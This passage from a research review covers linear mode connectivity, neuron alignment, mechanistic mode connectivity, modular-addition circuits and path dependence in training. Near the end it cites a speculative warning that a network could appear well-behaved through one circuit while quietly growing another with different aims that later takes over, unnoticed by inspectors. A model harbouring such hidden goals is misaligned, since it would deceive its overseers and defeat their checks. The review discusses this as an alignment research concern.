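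Finding the right order is difficult because a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁵⁰⁰ equivalent orderings. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried several methods. One pairs up neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. Another reorders the neurons to bring the two networks' weights as close together as possible. No efficient method can solve the second problem exactly in general, so they reorder one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

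Reordering removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits and between very wide ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10. It lowered the barrier by 67% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The method failed on networks of ordinary width, in the early stages of training, and with some learning rates. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line. SGD did not produce these networks, so they do not contradict the conjecture, but they show that it depends on which solutions SGD reaches and not just on the architecture.

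This is better evidence than Entezari and colleagues had. As Ainsworth and colleagues explain, the earlier experiments found that barriers between independently trained networks resemble barriers between reordered copies of one network. The same resemblance would appear if every pair of solutions had a barrier between them, whatever the order of their neurons.

Other results suggest that neuron order does not fully explain the barriers. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found notable barriers between convolutional networks after reordering, and concluded that SGD with a high learning rate seems to reach solutions that differ by more than neuron order. In 2026, Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers between aligned ResNet-20s of standard and double width. But these barriers are hard to interpret, because the networks may have different circuits,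 the search may have missed a better order, or one network may use two neurons for a job that the other does with one.

### Aligning transformers

Transformers allow many more changes that leave the output the same. An attention head, for example, uses its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through their product, and for any invertible matrix M

(QM)(M⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ

so two heads can have very different weights and compute the same attention scores. Rotating the vectors that pass between layers also changes nothing if the neighbouring weights rotate to match. By allowing for such changes as well as reordering, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found lines with little or no barrier between independently trained image transformers and between GPT-2 language models.

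Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to models with billions of parameters. They start by matching weights, then use gradient descent to adjust both models' rotations and similar transformations so that the loss falls at random points on the line between them. These are the barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

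| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The adjustment by gradient descent accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the barrier. Matching weights alone left a barrier of 4.75 for Pythia-1B, slightly higher than before matching.

Li and Shen describe the models in each pair as independently trained, but it is unclear how independent they were. One Pythia model was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Li and Shen do not report whether the two started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, the result would be weaker evidence about unrelated runs, although the original barrier of 3.74 shows that the models had moved well apart.

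The figure of 0.18 also understates the difference between the Pythia-6.9B models. The alignment was trained on WikiText, and the loss a tenth of the way along the line was about 0.3 lower than at the nearer end. It then rose by 0.48 to the peak. Low loss on WikiText also did not preserve the models' other abilities. Although the two original Pythia-1B models come from the same family, the network between them answered only 64% of questions on a science test, compared with 84% for an original model.

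For OLMo-7B, a barrier of 1.53 means that the network at the peak gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, about a fifth of the probability that the original models give it. The barrier could reflect different circuits or an incomplete alignment. Model size alone does not explain it, since the two Pythia models are nearly as large. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training may all matter.

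### Networks that behave differently

To test whether barriers separate different circuits, researchers need networks that they know work differently. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found such networks among copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the random seed differed. The seed set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

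The finished networks did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their scores varied on a set of trick questions. For example, "The pilot called the nurse" does not follow from "The nurse called the pilot", but a network that only checks whether the words overlap will classify it as following. Juneja and colleagues compared the five networks that did best on such questions with the five that did worst. Lines between networks in the same group had little or no barrier, while lines between networks in different groups had large ones.

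They then grouped all the networks by the largest barrier on any segment of the line between each pair. Two clusters emerged, one sensitive to sentence structure and the other mostly to which words appeared. Cluster membership predicted performance on the trick questions far better than the sharpness of each minimum did. Networks trained to recognise paraphrases or to judge grammar also split into clusters.

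This is good evidence that a barrier can reflect a difference in how networks work. Because the networks shared pretrained weights, the barrier is unlikely to come only from their neurons being in different orders. But networks near the boundary between clusters behaved a little like those on the other side, so the clusters were not cleanly separate.

During fine-tuning on the paraphrase task, networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, while some near the boundary moved to the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the clusters are distinct local minima that can trap training. Their measurements do not establish this, because they tested only straight lines between networks and measured the loss on held-out examples, whereas training minimizes the loss on the training examples.

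They found that on the line between two networks that relied on word overlap, the loss on the trick questions fell well below its value at the ends, though accuracy did not always improve. Training had therefore missed networks in the same region that generalised better by this measure, even though no large barrier separated them from the ones it found.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, deliberately trained networks to classify images using different features. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while networks trained without boxes relied on the pictured object. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture, leave their predictions unaffected.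 No straight low-loss line connected the two kinds of network, even after their neurons were reordered.

They then tried to remove the reliance on the box by fine-tuning networks on 2,500 images without boxes. For networks whose original training set had boxes in 90% of images, the results were:

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy without boxes | Accuracy when only the box is informative |
|---|---|---|
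| Low learning rate | 64.7% | 90.7% |
| Medium learning rate | 67.2% | 46.6% |
| Connectivity-based | 67.9% | 13.1% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, a network had learned to classify images without the box but still relied on it when it was present. In related experiments on straight paths through parameter space, low learning rates usually left the network connected to its starting point, while high rates produced a barrier and changed the network's mechanism.

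The third method creates a barrier on the line back to the original network. It also trains the network to represent images the same way with and without the box. Both parts were necessary because the barrier helped change the mechanism but did not ensure that the new mechanism was the one the researchers wanted.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no low-loss line connects two networks, even after reordering neurons and making similar changes, the networks must be mechanistically different. They derive this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. The conjecture is hard to refute because a barrier could always come from an imperfect alignment. Comparing Kiss and colleagues' narrow ResNet-20s would be a useful test. If two of them ignore all the same changes to their inputs but still have a large barrier between them under every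 known alignment method, the conjecture would be in doubt.

### Different circuits without a barrier

The evidence that different circuits always have a barrier between them is much weaker. Lubana and colleagues also found curved paths, each with a single adjustable bend, between networks that used the box and networks that used the object. The loss on the training task stayed low along these paths while the mechanism changed.

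They also state a theorem that such paths always exist in large enough networks, but it relies on the demanding width condition in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, so the curved paths are more relevant to ordinary networks than the theorem is.

Models that use different mechanisms can be connected by a straight line in parameter space along which the training loss does not rise. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data x₁ and x₂ both equal the correct answer. With weights (1, 0) the model uses only the first input, and with (0, 1) it uses only the second, but every mixture, such as (0.3, 0.7), also fits the training data perfectly. The models at the two ends make different predictions on new data where x₁ and x₂ differ. Lubana and colleagues expect such connections mainly when the two mechanisms are about equally complex.

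In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the solutions reached by AdamW and a newer optimiser called Muon. They proved that a barrier separates these solutions in a small two-layer network. In GPT-2 models, the two optimisers produced weight matrices with visibly different distributions of singular values, but a low-loss path connected the solutions, and the distribution changed smoothly along it. Large structural differences therefore don't require a barrier, although different singular values need not mean different circuits.

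In grokking, ordinary training takes a network from a memorising circuit to a general one. Both circuits grow in the same weights, and Truong and colleagues' networks went from relying on the first to relying on the second without any noise. Since descent alone took them there, the networks were already in the general solution's basin when they had only memorised.

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* draws the same conclusion from the gradual growth of the general circuit. It suggests picturing the loss landscape as the sum of two landscapes, one for each algorithm. Gradient descent can make progress in both at once, but the total loss mostly reflects progress on the algorithm that currently determines the output.

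A commenter replied that the network passes through dozens of basins on the way, because points in one basin must share the same internal computation. Under that definition, adding any piece of circuitry moves the network to a new basin. Each basin then holds one algorithm by definition, and the network can move from one basin to the next without meeting a barrier, so the disagreement is largely about what "basin" means.

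### What counts as a different circuit

Modular addition shows how hard it can be to decide whether two circuits are different. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that small transformers learn at least two algorithms for it, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm is the one Nanda and colleagues described. The "pizza" algorithm uses the point midway between the positions of the two numbers being added.

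To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, for example, the algorithm places them at 240° and 180°, as on a clock face. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is the position of 2. The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. A circle with one frequency can handle pairs that fail on another, which may be why these networks often contain several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm.

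Whether networks learned the clock or the pizza algorithm changed sharply with their width and the strength of their attention. Changing either also changes the landscape, so this transition does not show that the two algorithms occupy separate basins of one landscape. Testing that would require searching for low-loss paths between clock and pizza networks with identical architectures. Tian and colleagues have already found such paths between independently trained networks for addition modulo 97. Checking which algorithm each of those networks used might answer the question without further training.

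*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In a network for addition modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 repeats its response about every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 numbers, so its response roughly indicates the remainder after division by 4. Groups of neurons with other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and together these identify the answer. This resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. The paper finds this pattern in both kinds of network.

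Whether the two networks have "different circuits" therefore depends on the level of description. If both always gave the right answer, they would respond identically to every change in the input, so Lubana and colleagues' definition would not separate them. Juneja and colleagues' clusters also differ in behaviour, which implies some difference in computation but does not identify the circuits responsible.

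### Circuits that grow in small steps

Several circuits may share a basin because of the way training builds them. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* illustrates why SGD favours circuits that can grow in small, useful steps. It compares two circuits that each require 10 correct parameters with one circuit that requires 20. If the two smaller circuits are each useful alone, training can find them one after the other.

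In a blind search where each parameter has an even chance of being right, finding two 10-parameter circuits separately takes about 2 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 2,000 tries, while getting all 20 parameters right at once takes about a million. Even a simpler solution with 15 parameters would take about 33,000 tries if it were useless until complete. The effect is smaller under gradient descent, which is not a blind search, but the same reasoning applies when a partly built circuit receives almost no gradient.

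An experiment in the post tested a related prediction, that a network will learn two solutions if both are available and about equally complex. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either was enough to determine the class. The network learned to use both at similar rates, with largely independent parts for each.

A network that uses both the digits and the patterns has a lower loss than one that uses either alone. Suppose each part assigns all probability to the right class on 90% of images and equal probability to ten classes on the rest. Its loss is 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. If the two parts fail independently, both fail on only 1% of images, and the combined network's loss is about 0.023. Switching off either part moves the network up what the post calls a sloped canyon, and both canyons lead down to the combined solution. A digits-only network and a patterns-only network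 would then be connected by a path through the combined network, along which the loss never rises above that of the worse of the two.

This experiment supports the idea that circuits can grow side by side, but it does not show that training tends to produce many small circuits rather than a simpler single one, because the two solutions were designed to be about equally complex. In the same post, circuits for modular addition often formed in pairs or threes, which we would not expect from a search that takes one easy step at a time.

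Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images that all contained a box, which made one solution much easier, and the networks came to rely on the box alone. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an algorithm that already fits the data leaves little error for a second one to reduce. So whether two circuits grow together probably depends on how quickly the first removes the error that would drive the second's growth.

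### Whether early chance fixes the outcome

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger introduced the term "path dependence" to alignment research in 2022 to describe how much small changes during training affect how the final network generalises. If path dependence is high, early interventions could have lasting effects, and two developers using similar methods could end up with models that behave differently. The final model depends mainly on the task, the architecture and the general biases of training when path dependence is low.

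Frankle and colleagues showed that after some point in training, the order of the remaining data no longer affects which linearly connected region a classifier reaches. This result is often relevant to the debate but doesn't settle it, because they did not check whether networks in different regions used different circuits, and many of these regions may turn out to be the same once the networks are aligned.

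Juneja and colleagues' results are closer to what the claim requires, because seeds alone led to different behaviour and the networks near the centre of a cluster stayed there. But variation between seeds is not enough to show high path dependence, which requires something about the course of training to change how likely each outcome is. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD produces particular functions about as often as a Bayesian sampler would. Two draws from such a sampler can also differ greatly, even though it has no training history.

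Recent work has found many tasks on which training succeeds with some random seeds and fails with others. In the experiments from 2026 described earlier, three of Wei's ten smallest automata learned to multiply, and about one in ten of Zarechnev's adders succeeded with the original training data. Such a split may reflect two basins, but it can also arise because training stops after a fixed number of steps. If every run has the same chance of escaping a plateau at each step, and escape takes 2.8 times the length of training on average, about three runs in ten will succeed. The others would succeed if training continued. In the grokking experiments of Bi and colleagues, the final states did not divide into two clear groups.

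Circuits growing side by side also make it harder for alignment researchers to draw conclusions from a network's early behaviour. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* warns that a network could behave well because of one circuit while slowly building another with different aims, and that the second circuit would take over once it achieved a lower loss. Choosing a good basin early would then offer little protection, and researchers inspecting the network might mistake the second circuit for noise. This is speculation based on a small network with far more parameters than its task needed, and the post expresses doubt that large language models work the same way.

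Applying Frankle and colleagues' method to Juneja and colleagues' classifiers would test the claim directly. Researchers could save ten networks early in fine-tuning, then train ten copies of each on the remaining data, using a different order for every copy. If all the copies of each network end with the same strategy but the ten networks differ, the choice was already fixed when they were saved. If the copies of every network divide between the strategies in the same proportions, the choice depends on chance later in training. Repeating this at several save points would show when the choice is made, and searching for curved low-loss paths between the finished copies would show whether a barrier is involved.
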